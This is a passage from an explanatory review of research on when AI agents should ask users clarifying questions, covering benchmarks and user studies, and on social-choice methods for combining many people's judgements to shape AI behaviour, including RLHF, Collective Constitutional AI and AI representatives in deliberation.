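Rewarding task success alone, with no penalty for taking up the user's time, produced almost the same accuracy, 56.8, but made much more work for the user. Only 42% of those sessions counted as low effort, compared with 76% under the full set of rewards.

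Sun and colleagues then recruited 33 people with programming experience to work with the agent on software faults. They rated the trained agent 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the untrained model and 3.79 for GPT-5, which fixed more of the faults (85% against 71%). In 79% of cases they thought the trained agent had asked roughly the right number of questions, but it asked more high-effort questions than the other models did. Some people complained that its questions were excessive or generic, or that it repeated itself when they couldn't supply a detail.

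### Whether ordinary models ask

Most people use models that have not had this training. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 500 requests that each lacked a crucial piece of information. A language model wrote the requests, and another marked each reply out of ten. It took off four points, for example, if the reply's questions missed the most important gap.

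The average score was 24.2%, and twelve of the older models scored under 10%. The newest models at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62.2% and 81.4%. These scores measure how well the models asked questions, not how often they asked. One older model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 66.9%, but its score dropped when the researchers added almost anything to the request, even a word limit.

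Every request in this test called for a question, so a model that always asked would score well even if it annoyed people whose requests were clear. Sturgeon and colleagues add that an experienced user may know that a request is ambiguous and still prefer an immediate best guess. The test also stopped after one reply, so it did not measure whether a model could use the answer to its question.

### Facts that change the plan

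Tang and colleagues built a test, Ask2Decide, that evaluates an agent's questions by the plan the agent then makes. It has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The agent gets a short request and the organisation's records, which are incomplete or out of date. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knows the facts missing from the records. For example, a truck may have broken down that morning, or a nurse's certificate may have lapsed although the records still list her for the job.

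The operator can send up to 15 messages but answers only specific questions. The operator will tell the agent when vehicle 1 has to be back, for example, but not whether there are any other constraints, because otherwise one general question would reveal every hidden fact. In this respect the test is harder than real life, where a dispatcher would probably answer the general question by mentioning at least some of the day's problems.

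A solver, a program that finds the best possible plan, then scores the agent's first plan against the true facts. The loss is 0 for the best plan and 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out. For any other plan, the loss is how far it falls short of the best plan, as a fraction of the best plan's cost or profit.

The solver also calculates how much it can cost not to know a fact, which Tang and colleagues call regret. An agent that hasn't asked about a fact has to commit to one plan without knowing whether the fact holds. The regret is the worst-case loss of the safest plan:

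Δ = min over plans x of max{loss of x if the fact holds, loss of x if it doesn't}

One task is to plan door-to-door rides for two vehicles over the shortest total distance. According to the records, vehicle 1 must be back at the depot by 11:40, but today it must be back by 10:00. Suppose the shortest plan for an 11:40 return covers 100 km and the shortest plan for a 10:00 return covers 135.3 km. If the agent picks the 100 km plan and the vehicle is due at 10:00, the plan is infeasible and the loss is 1. The 135.3 km plan works either way. It is the best possible plan if the vehicle is due at 10:00, and 35.3% longer than necessary if the vehicle is free until 11:40. The longer plan is therefore the safest, and the regret is 0.353. (That is the true figure for this fact, though the distances are only illustrative.)

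The operator also knows that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. The regret here is 0 because a best plan already has vehicle 2 back by then, though the fact sounds just as important. Tang and colleagues call this kind of harmless look-alike a twin. The 43 tasks contain 95 twins among 235 hidden facts. An agent that asks about everything will learn about both vehicles, while one that thinks about its plan should ask mainly about vehicle 1.

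The regret for a hidden fact depends on what else the agent knows. For an agent that knows every other hidden fact, the regret for vehicle 1's return time falls to 0.007, probably because the other facts already force a similar plan. Another hidden fact is an unwritten rule that no ride may last longer than 25 minutes. The regret for that rule is zero for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.141 for an agent that knows everything else. So an agent can't just rank its questions at the start and work down the list.

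A question that would reveal bad news is not always worth asking either. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the highest possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe, so the regret is 0. The true price of maltose does change the best recipe, and its regret is 0.093.

Unlike the value-of-asking formula, regret is convenient for a test because a solver can calculate it without anyone guessing how likely the fact is. It would be a less sensible guide for an agent with a limited number of questions, which might use them to ask about disasters that almost never happen.

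### How four models did

Between 5% and 28% of the models' first plans were infeasible when they had every fact from the start, compared with between 58% and 98% when they had to ask for the hidden facts.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan infeasible | Learned facts that mattered | Learned twins | Final plan infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% | 42% |
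| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% | 44% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% | 58% |

GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions. The other three learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins, so they were only slightly better than an agent that asked without considering its plan. Even this advantage is uncertain. GPT-6.1 Sol's plausible ranges overlap, at 42–63% for facts that mattered and 30–53% for twins. On the 17 larger tasks for which the solver could prove the best plan, GPT-6.1 Sol asked more questions (11.2 per task) but learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the twins.

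These models could plan reasonably well from complete information, and most of them were willing to ask questions, but they were bad at identifying which missing facts would change the plan. Tang and colleagues suggest letting the agent use a solver to rank its questions by regret, but they haven't tested this. People played only the operator, so the results don't show how well a human planner would have chosen questions under the same rules.

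If the operator rejected a plan, the agent could revise it up to twice. These revisions helped every model, including GLM-5.3 Flash, whose share of infeasible plans fell from 98% to 58%. Being told that something was wrong partly made up for its failure to ask, but this works only if somebody checks the plan before anyone acts on it.

### Asking too little and asking too much

An agent that knows its user well doesn't need to ask about everything a request leaves out. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that operate a phone for an imaginary user, Jordan Avery. The agents could read a log of 3,051 things Avery had done on the phone. If Avery asks for a table at "my usual restaurant" tomorrow, the agent can find the restaurant in the log, but it has to ask for the time and the number of guests.

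The 130 tasks had an average of 0.89 details that only Avery could supply. The seven agents asked between 0.08 and 0.35 times per task, and the best obtained only about 44% of these details. They usually guessed instead. One agent, told to book a return trip, accepted the dates the app had filled in without considering that Avery might want to choose them. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, carried out 91.6% of the required operations but got everything right on only 47.7% of the tasks.

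Ning and colleagues then had two of the agents look for gaps and ask about them before starting. This solved much of the problem but created a new one.

| | Claude Sonnet 5, as usual | Claude Sonnet 5, asking first | Qwen3.8-27B, as usual | Qwen3.8-27B, asking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of needed details obtained | 25.7% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 69.0% |
| Share of requests for information that were necessary | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |
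| Messages to the user per task | 0.24 | 1.37 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Tasks completely right | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |

More than half of the information Claude Sonnet 5 now requested was irrelevant, already in the log, or something it had asked for before. Even so, it got more tasks completely right, sending about eight extra messages for each additional one. That seems worthwhile for an expensive trip, but not for a playlist.

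Agents that knew more about the user were no better at recognising what they still had to ask. With the full log instead of no history, Qwen3.8-27B asked fewer unnecessary questions but also obtained fewer of the details that only Avery knew (21.2% versus 33.6%). A long record of what someone usually does can lead an agent to guess what she wants today when it should ask.

### When to act without asking

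Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, give a rule for deciding whether a missing preference matters:

1. If some action is acceptable whatever the preference turns out to be, take it.
2. If there is an acceptable action for each possible preference, but none that suits them all, ask.
3. If no action meets the requirements, propose the cheapest permitted change to them, together with an action that would then work.

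Suppose friends are choosing a flat together, and the agent doesn't know whether one of them would rather have a balcony or a second bathroom. If the same flat is best for the group either way, the agent should choose it without asking. If the best flat depends on the answer, it should ask. If no flat is within both their budget and their maximum commute, knowing this preference won't help, so the agent should suggest raising the budget or accepting a longer commute.

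The rule ignores probabilities and the burden of asking. An agent following it would ask about a preference even if it were 99% sure of the answer and little depended on it. An agent with a busy user should probably be more willing to guess. But the rule is useful for testing because a solver can determine the right response without knowing how confident the agent should be.

Li and colleagues gave several models 4,320 problems in matched pairs. One version in each pair called for action, and the other called for a question or a change in the requirements. GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response in 92.6% of cases. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on problems where it should have acted, so it failed on about 14% of those problems and less than 1% of the others. Claude Sonnet 5 made 551 errors, 468 of them on problems where it should have acted.

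This looks like the opposite of what happened on Avery's phone, where the same Claude model asked too little. The difference is probably that the missing preference was easier to notice in the matched pairs, where the prompts described it and offered asking as a possible response. On the phone, the agent had to notice for itself that nobody had chosen the dates, and the app offered a default that let it carry on. Ning and colleagues found something similar in their own test, where agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when Avery's preferred option was unavailable. Models seem to respond more to signs that something is missing than to whether it matters.

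More exact instructions reduced the errors. Li and colleagues specified what a complete answer should contain and told the model to supply evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. On 2,160 of the problems, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 97.6%. Listing the best action for each preference makes it easy to see whether the actions are all the same, which is the test in the first step of the rule.

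### Why people check less after answering

Most of these tests measure how questions affect the agent, but questions also affect the person who answers them. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this with 180 people who used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or organising a group dinner. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before recommending a plan, and gave the other half a plan straight away.

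Each participant faced three decisions, each with three firm requirements. The researchers had prepared the plans in advance so that one met every requirement and the other two each broke one requirement. In a decision about a smart lock, for example, the assistant might ask whether the person wanted to install it themselves. The plan would then respect their answer but recommend a lock that took two weeks to arrive, when the person needed it within one. Participants could see the requirements on the screen and could ask for changes.

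| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt the assistant understood what mattered, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Average time spent reading the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed plan unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed the flaw | 50% | 40% (could be chance) |

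People who had answered questions were more satisfied and accepted more of the flawed plans. They also felt less need to double-check, although they did not report more trust in the assistant. In a written request for changes, they identified the flaw in 30% of flawed plans, compared with 38% in the other group, but chance could explain that difference.

They also accepted more of the correct plans, by about the same margin. The gap in acceptance rates between correct and flawed plans was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them, so the questions made people more willing to accept any plan without making them noticeably worse at telling good plans from bad ones. If one plan in ten were flawed, people who had answered questions would accept one or two more flawed plans and about 13 more correct ones out of every 100 plans. Some of the extra acceptance was justified, since the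 plans followed preferences that people had just stated. Requests for changes based on personal preference fell from 19% of plans to 11%.

People were worse at catching flaws in the parts of the plan that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of the plans with a flaw in one of those parts, compared with 43% of the plans with a flaw elsewhere, and identified the flaw in 23% of cases, compared with 37%.

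Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that answering a question makes the topic feel settled. Someone who has discussed how to install the lock may feel that the assistant has dealt with installation, although it never asked about the deadline. The other is that a plan that reflects the person's answer looks carefully made, so they read it less closely. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the assistant always used the answers it received. People may also have read faster because the questions had already introduced them to the options.

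Under either explanation, asking questions first can make the user's later corrections less effective. Her answers cover only what the agent thought to ask, and correcting the plan is her chance to raise everything else. As with the village votes in Indonesia, feeling heard is no evidence that the plan is right. If she corrects less because she feels understood, the agent's mistaken assumptions are more likely to survive.

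The experiment doesn't show that assistants should stop asking. Both groups got the same number of flawed plans, whereas in practice a good question should prevent some flaws. The participants also had little at stake, and people might read more carefully before paying for a flat. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant should check its own work most carefully in the areas it asked about, and tell the user which requirements it has checked. It could also ask the user to compare the finished plan with their requirements. They haven't tested any of this.

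### What simulated users hide

Researchers usually test and train these agents on simulated users, because working with real people is slow and expensive. To check how realistic simulated users are, Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions and compared their replies with those of a language model given only simple instructions.

People and the simulated user differed most after the agent proposed a wrong plan. In 43% of their replies, people rejected the plan or hinted at a problem without giving the fact that would have corrected it. The simulated user left out the fact in 7%. If the plan brings vehicle 1 back at 11:00, a person may just say that it won't work, while the simulated user explains that the vehicle is due at 10:00. An agent tested only on the simulated user will seem better at learning from correction than it is, because nearly every rejection includes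 the fact it needs.

The effect on the plans was smaller. With the simulated user, 48.5% of first plans and 6.1% of final plans were infeasible, compared with 32.9% and 7.6% with people. Tang and colleagues then built a better simulated user that copies how often people reject, hint or explain. It left out the correcting fact in 48% of replies, close to the human rate. It also withheld facts from the models in the main test, so those results don't depend on an unrealistically helpful user.

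The people in this study were also playing a part. They weren't dispatchers, and they read the hidden facts from notes, with instructions to answer only specific questions. A real dispatcher who needs the van back might explain the problem at once, or might be too busy to reply at all. The 43% figure is good evidence that people are less forthcoming than a language model, but it doesn't reliably show how often users leave things out in ordinary work.

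Simulated users also have definite answers ready. Avery's wishes were in a file that the language model consulted, and 96.6% of the replies the researchers inspected matched the file and added nothing. Someone planning a real trip may not have decided when to travel, and may work it out only when the agent asks. Simulated users don't get tired of questions either, though researchers can penalize the agent for asking them, as Sun and colleagues did. Their penalty was only partly right, since the agent that had learned in training to avoid difficult questions asked real programmers more of them.

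The loss of scrutiny that Zheng and colleagues measured would be hard to detect in Ask2Decide, because its operators could see a check of each plan against the true facts and had no need to read the plan closely. It is even harder to detect with simulated users. A simulated user with the same check will catch a late return no matter how many pleasant questions the agent asked first. To find out whether questions make people careless, researchers have to give people flawed plans and have them find the flaws themselves.

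## Combining the judgements of many people to guide AI systems

An assistant with one user can ask her what she wants and do it. The developer of an AI system has to set default behaviour for millions of people, and if it asks them, they will disagree. Better questions can clear up misunderstandings, but some people understand the options and still want different things. The developer then needs a rule for combining their judgements, and different rules can turn the same answers into different decisions.

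### Nine people and a speech

Suppose nine people are deciding what an AI system should do when a user asks for a speech in favour of a new tax. It could

- write the speech as requested (X),
- write it and add a short note on the arguments against the tax (Y), or
- write it and add a long note (Z).

Five people would rather have no note (X), but prefer a short note (Y) to a long one (Z), so they rank X over Y over Z. The other four want a note and also prefer a short one, so they rank Y over Z over X.

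Suppose five people rank three options in the order X, Y, Z, and four people rank them Y, Z, X. X wins by majority rule, because five of the nine people prefer it to Y and the same five prefer it to Z. Y wins by a Borda count, which gives each option 2 points for every person who ranks it first, 1 point for every second place and 0 for every last place. Y gets 5 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 13 points, X gets 5 × 2 = 10, and Z gets 4.

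Both results are defensible, because most people rank X first and Y is the only option that nobody ranks last. Asking the nine people again wouldn't help, because they have already said exactly what they want.

Including Z makes Y win, even though all nine people rank Z below Y. If X and Y were the only options, X would win the Borda count by 5 points to 4. Whoever chooses the options can therefore make Y win by adding a slightly worse version of Y. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues call such near-copies clones in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), and warn that they may be common among a chatbot's possible answers.

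### Arrow's theorem and false answers

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings avoids every problem of this kind. He asked for a rule that meets four conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- It produces a complete and consistent group ranking, so that if X is above Y and Y is above Z, X is above Z.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranking puts X above Y.
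- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of Z.

With three or more options, the only rules that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences decide the group's, whatever the others want. The Borda count breaks the last condition, as the nine people's rankings show. Majority voting on each pair of options can break the second. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 12 of 23 voters prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

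| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 |
| A, C, B | 4 |
| B, C, A | 9 |
| C, A, B | 4 |
| C, B, A | 2 |

Three well-known rules pick three different winners from these votes. C wins the Borda count with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first-place votes, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. The ranked pairs rule ignores the narrowest majority, A's over B, so B wins.

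People can also gain by answering falsely. If the five people who want no note claim to rank Z above Y, Y falls to 8 points and X wins with 10. If the other four expect this and claim to like Z best, Z wins with 13, although all nine people actually prefer Y to Z. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every reasonable voting rule sometimes gives people a reason to misreport their preferences.

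Some rules give people less reason to exaggerate in particular settings. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a rater who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. If she answers honestly, the average is 5. If she gives it 0, the average drops to 4, which is closer to what she wants. The median is 6 in both cases, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. But the median ignores how strongly she objects, even if she has a good reason.

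### Pooled comparisons are already a vote

Developers commonly train language models on people's comparisons. A rater sees two responses to the same request and picks the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns to give each response a score that explains the raters' choices, and the developer trains the language model to write responses that score highly. This method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The usual formula for the scores is

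Pr(a rater prefers a to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

where u(a) and u(b) are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores mean that either choice is equally likely, and a lead of one point means that raters should pick the better response about 73% of the time. Each response has only one score, so the formula treats a disagreement between two raters as if one person had answered inconsistently.

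Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this method ranks responses by Borda count if data is unlimited and every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared. In the example of the speech, people prefer Y to X in 4 of 9 comparisons and Y to Z in all 9, for an average of 72%. The average is 56% for X and 22% for Z. Each average is the option's Borda points divided by 18, the maximum. An AI system trained on the nine people's comparisons would add the short note (Y), although a majority wants none (X) and nobody decided to use a Borda count.

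Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is American aid for students from poor families. Suppose 80% of users find the information a slight nuisance (−1) and 20% badly need it (+20). Including it has an average value of +3.2 per user, but users prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

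A comparison records which response someone prefers but not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from such data, however much of it there is. The scores usually computed from comparisons rank responses correctly if people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every response, but they can go wrong when one response matters a great deal to a few people.

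The researchers also propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data, such as the rater's income, affects people's judgements. They tested the model on comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others whether a response avoided harm. The ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving one. A version of the new model that scored each response by the low end of its range did so for 13%, and was only two percentage points less accurate at recognising helpful answers.

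This caution suits dangerous requests, but it could also count against mentioning the Pell Grant, since information that most users find a nuisance has a low score at the bottom of its range. The wide range shows that people disagree, but the developer still has to decide whose judgement to follow.

### Choosing the rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should deliberately choose the rule for combining people's judgements. In one proposal, several people rank the same set of responses, and the developer combines their rankings using a stated rule and trains the reward model on the result. In another, the developer trains a model to predict how each kind of person would rate a response, then combines the predicted ratings of a representative population. This could give poorer students their proper share of influence even if few of them were raters.

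Proponents of combining many people's judgements expect the resulting AI system to be fairer, overlook less and be accepted by more people. Having several people judge every request costs more than ordinary training. Another proposal relies on predictions of people's judgements, but in Pew Research Center's test, simulated survey respondents often made divided groups look nearly unanimous.

Although every rule has some flaw, Arrow's theorem doesn't imply that the Borda count is as good as any other, because the flaws differ and some matter more than others in a given setting. Conitzer and colleagues point out that the Borda count is especially vulnerable to clones, and a developer that generates the responses itself could easily produce many. A rule has the same effects whether or not the developer states it, but stating it lets critics check for this kind of problem, which few people would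 otherwise know to look for.

### Principles from the American public

In 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried using a stated rule. They built on Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model judges responses by a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they let the public write the list.

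The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, leaving out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. On a website called Polis, participants could agree or disagree with short statements about how an AI system should behave. After voting on at least 30, they could add their own. Participants cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant suggestions, which left 275 statements.

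Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share who agreed in one group by the share who agreed in the other. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other, and 90% of the large group and 50% of the small one support a statement. Its overall support is 77%, but it scores only 0.45. A statement that 75% of each group supports scores 0.56, so it ranks higher despite having slightly less support overall.

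The final list contained the 95 highest-scoring ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. The lowest score on the list was about 0.72, which requires roughly 85% agreement in both groups. About half of the concepts also appeared in Anthropic's constitution. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They did equally well on language and mathematics tests. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. It answered "Was the moon landing faked?" with the scientific evidence, while the other model refused. But it declined to give political opinions more often, and its answers were a little further from those of Americans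 of every political leaning.

This comparison is better evidence than most consultations provide, because the second model shows what the developer would have built without the public's list. The comparison shows that the public's principles changed the model's behaviour, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed those principles. The raters who compared the two models were not the people who voted on the principles, so the experiment doesn't show whether the voters would have liked the result.

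Both were small research models. Anthropic later said it had added one principle from this research, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, in which principles chosen by most participants govern everybody. The scoring partly addresses this objection, because a principle fails if either group strongly opposes it. But the scoring protects only minorities that show up as a group in the voting. Deaf users, for example, might be scattered across both groups and lose every vote on a matter that affects only them.

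The scoring also favours principles that hardly anyone disputes. Some of the statements participants submitted directly opposed each other. Anthropic gives the example of one that put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Huang and colleagues did not ask the public how to weigh principles against each other and left such conflicts to the model, so the vote didn't settle the conflicts where people most needed a decision.

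### Consultations by OpenAI and Meta

*Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey in which OpenAI asked about 1,000 people to judge particular responses instead of general principles. The participants lived in 19 countries, with a third in the United States, and all could read English. Each person saw between 5 and 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave.

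People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is hard to interpret, partly because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so its rankings may have matched people's for that reason, regardless of what the Model Spec contains. The average could also be 80% because everybody disagreed with a fifth of the rankings, or because the same fifth of people disagreed with nearly all of them. A developer might fix disagreement about some of the rankings by rewording a rule, but if one group disagreed with nearly all of them, the defaults would suit that group badly.

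Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI reviewed these internally, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a short news summary, says OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants, so nobody knows whether it understood them correctly.

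Meta has used Deliberative Polling, which surveys people before and after they discuss a question. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* covers a forum in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should deal with users. In November 2025, Meta joined Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash in asking 503 people in India and the United States how AI agents should be used and where they are most valuable, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*. Discussion lets people hear objections they hadn't thought of, a chance OpenAI's participants did not have. It also takes much more time, so fewer people can take part.

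### AI systems that draft a common statement

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a language model as a mediator. Participants write down their opinions, and the model drafts statements that the group might accept, then revises them in response to participants' criticisms. In a large British study, participants often preferred its statements to those of human mediators. But they still had to write opinions and criticisms, read the drafts and return for the next round.

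In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that burden. On their public website, an AI agent interviews its user, keeps notes on her views and joins discussions on her behalf, often without telling her at the time. Each agent writes an opinion, may propose a common statement, and ranks all the proposed statements. The website picks the winner by the Schulze method, which compares options in pairs and can choose a winner even when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The method would choose X from the nine people's rankings of the speech.

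After 140 discussions, Low and colleagues found that the agents' opinions were too alike. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical. The average was 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic, though there were only 33 of these. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes on their users did not write more distinctive opinions. This suggests that the agents were partly expressing the language model's usual view of a topic, though similar opinions could also come from similar users.

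Users could correct their agents at any time, and a weekly email pointed out something the agent had done that the user might disagree with. But only 8 of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site ever revised one. Correcting an agent's notes didn't change its earlier contributions, which the user had to find and change one by one. The low number of revisions isn't a sign that the agents were accurate, since Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, think that people don't bother to check when the outcome will change nothing.

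The winning statements also tended to be vague. Low and colleagues compared ten methods of producing a statement across ten discussions, with two language models as judges. The site's own method produced the statements that best suited the agents' views, but the judges rated them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 on whether they were specific enough to act on. A single language model, told to read all the opinions and write something specific, scored 3.9 and 2.9.

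Replacing the Schulze method with the formula from preference learning on the same rankings made little difference. In this test, the rule mattered less than which statements the agents could choose from. The villagers in Indonesia had a similar problem, because their vote could not pick a better project than those on the ballot.

### Agents that speak for people

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, ran a more controlled test of AI representatives. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety. For the topic of privacy, for instance, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. Each person tried three procedures in random order:

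- In direct discussion, the person debated the budget with four AI agents that played other people.
- With a pluralistic agent, the person gave an interview, and an agent then spoke for them in the discussion.
- With a single AI, the person gave an interview to one model, which wrote the budget without any discussion.

Most participants preferred to take part themselves. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated direct discussion 7.6, the pluralistic agent 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that pluralistic agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The satisfaction figure depends on the question used to measure it. The table gives each procedure's lead over the single AI in standard deviations, and the share of the gap closed is the agent's lead divided by that of direct discussion.

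| What participants rated | Lead of the agent | Lead of direct discussion | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the procedure | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Satisfaction, in a questionnaire after each procedure | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Satisfaction, comparing all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | about 58% |
| Satisfaction during the procedure | 0.08 | 0.20 | about 40% |

Even when participants joined the discussion directly, they talked only to AI agents, so the experiment doesn't measure how much people lose when an agent replaces them in a meeting with their neighbours. It also doesn't test whether agents can settle a real conflict, since the other people were imaginary. When Anthis and colleagues asked participants to compare an AI representative with a discussion among humans, which the participants hadn't tried, opinion split evenly. Participants said that their agents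 had mostly represented them accurately, though one felt that the agent had been "steamrolled".

People changed their own budgets slightly more after direct discussion (15.4 percentage points on average) than with an agent (13.9). Supporters of deliberation value it partly because people reconsider their views when they hear other arguments. An agent can argue for its user, but the user has less chance to learn from the replies.

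The researchers also ran 5,947 discussions in which agents represented simulated people. They measured an agent's influence by how close the final budget came to the one its person wanted. For example, if the person wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and the group split it equally, the differences add up to 40 points. Subtracting half of that from 100 gives a similarity of 80. Agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence.

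These advantages have nothing to do with how good a person's reasons are. Someone who knows how to instruct an agent, or can pay for a better model, would get more of what she wants. If everyone learned to give the same instructions, the agents might just become more long-winded and stubborn. Low and Duys point out that somebody could also send several agents to Habermolt. In the survey after the experiment, 80% of participants said they were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

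Anthis and colleagues introduced the budget because, when they first had agents draft policies in words, the agents already agreed and every discussion ended at the earliest opportunity. The agents' disagreements affected the result only once they had to divide a fixed sum. A group can easily agree that an AI system should respect both privacy and security without deciding what it should do when the two conflict.

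### Who counts as affected

Somebody has to decide who may vote before any vote is held, because even a vote on that question would need a list of voters. Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone the AI system will affect. For a widely used chatbot, this includes people who never use it, such as a tenant whose landlord uses it to write an eviction letter.

The exercises so far have asked much narrower groups. Anthropic's participants were Americans who had heard of generative AI, OpenAI's could read English, and Google DeepMind's belonged to an online survey panel. These limits were practical. Huang and colleagues, for example, excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI after getting poor data in a pilot. But someone who has never heard of chatbots may still apply for a job at a company that uses one to read applications.

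Developers could avoid some of the disagreement by letting users choose different settings, or by building different systems for different groups. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of diners who split up between two restaurants. This approach works well when the choice affects only the user. The college chatbot, for example, could ask each student whether she needs financial help, and nobody would have to vote on the Pell Grant. It doesn't work for the tenant, because the landlord chooses the settings.

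### Whether some answers should count for more

Most people expect each vote to count equally in an election. Conitzer and colleagues question whether the same norm should apply to feedback on AI systems, where some raters have more experience and others may have copied one another's opinions. Another reason to weight answers unequally is that some people stand to lose more than others. If each poorer student's answer about the Pell Grant counted five times as much as each other student's, the poorer students would win by 100 to 80.

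It is hard to say who should set such weights. If people report their own stakes, they have a reason to exaggerate. If the developer estimates the stakes, it is again relying on its own assessment. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving extra weight to the strongest preferences could also be dangerous, since people can feel very strongly about silencing someone else. A weight based on a visible fact, such as whether someone uses a screen reader, is harder to fake than one based on strength of feeling, but somebody still has to decide which facts matter.

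A developer could also keep equal votes but limit what the vote can decide. For example, it could guarantee that its chatbot works with screen readers and let users vote on how friendly it should sound. This protects blind users without measuring how much they care, but only if someone has thought of them in advance.

### People who cannot answer

AI systems can affect small children and animals, who can't fill in a survey. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that other people may need to represent them. This has the same difficulties as any use of proxies, and an animal or a baby can't later say whether the proxy guessed right. Someone must also decide how many votes the proxies get. If each child gets one vote, whoever represents children as a group could outvote many of the adults who speak for themselves.

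An adult whom nobody has asked is in a different position, because she could still answer. In *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*, Konya, Qiu and colleagues propose combining a language model with a statistical model to estimate a whole population's views from relatively few answers, which is useful when there are too many questions for everyone to answer. But predicting someone's vote accurately doesn't give anybody permission to cast it. Low and Duys accept this distinction and think AI representatives make most sense where people would otherwise have no say because consulting them costs too much. That seems right, as long as the developer doesn't use the substitute as a reason to stop asking people who could have taken part.

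### Whether the answers bind the developer

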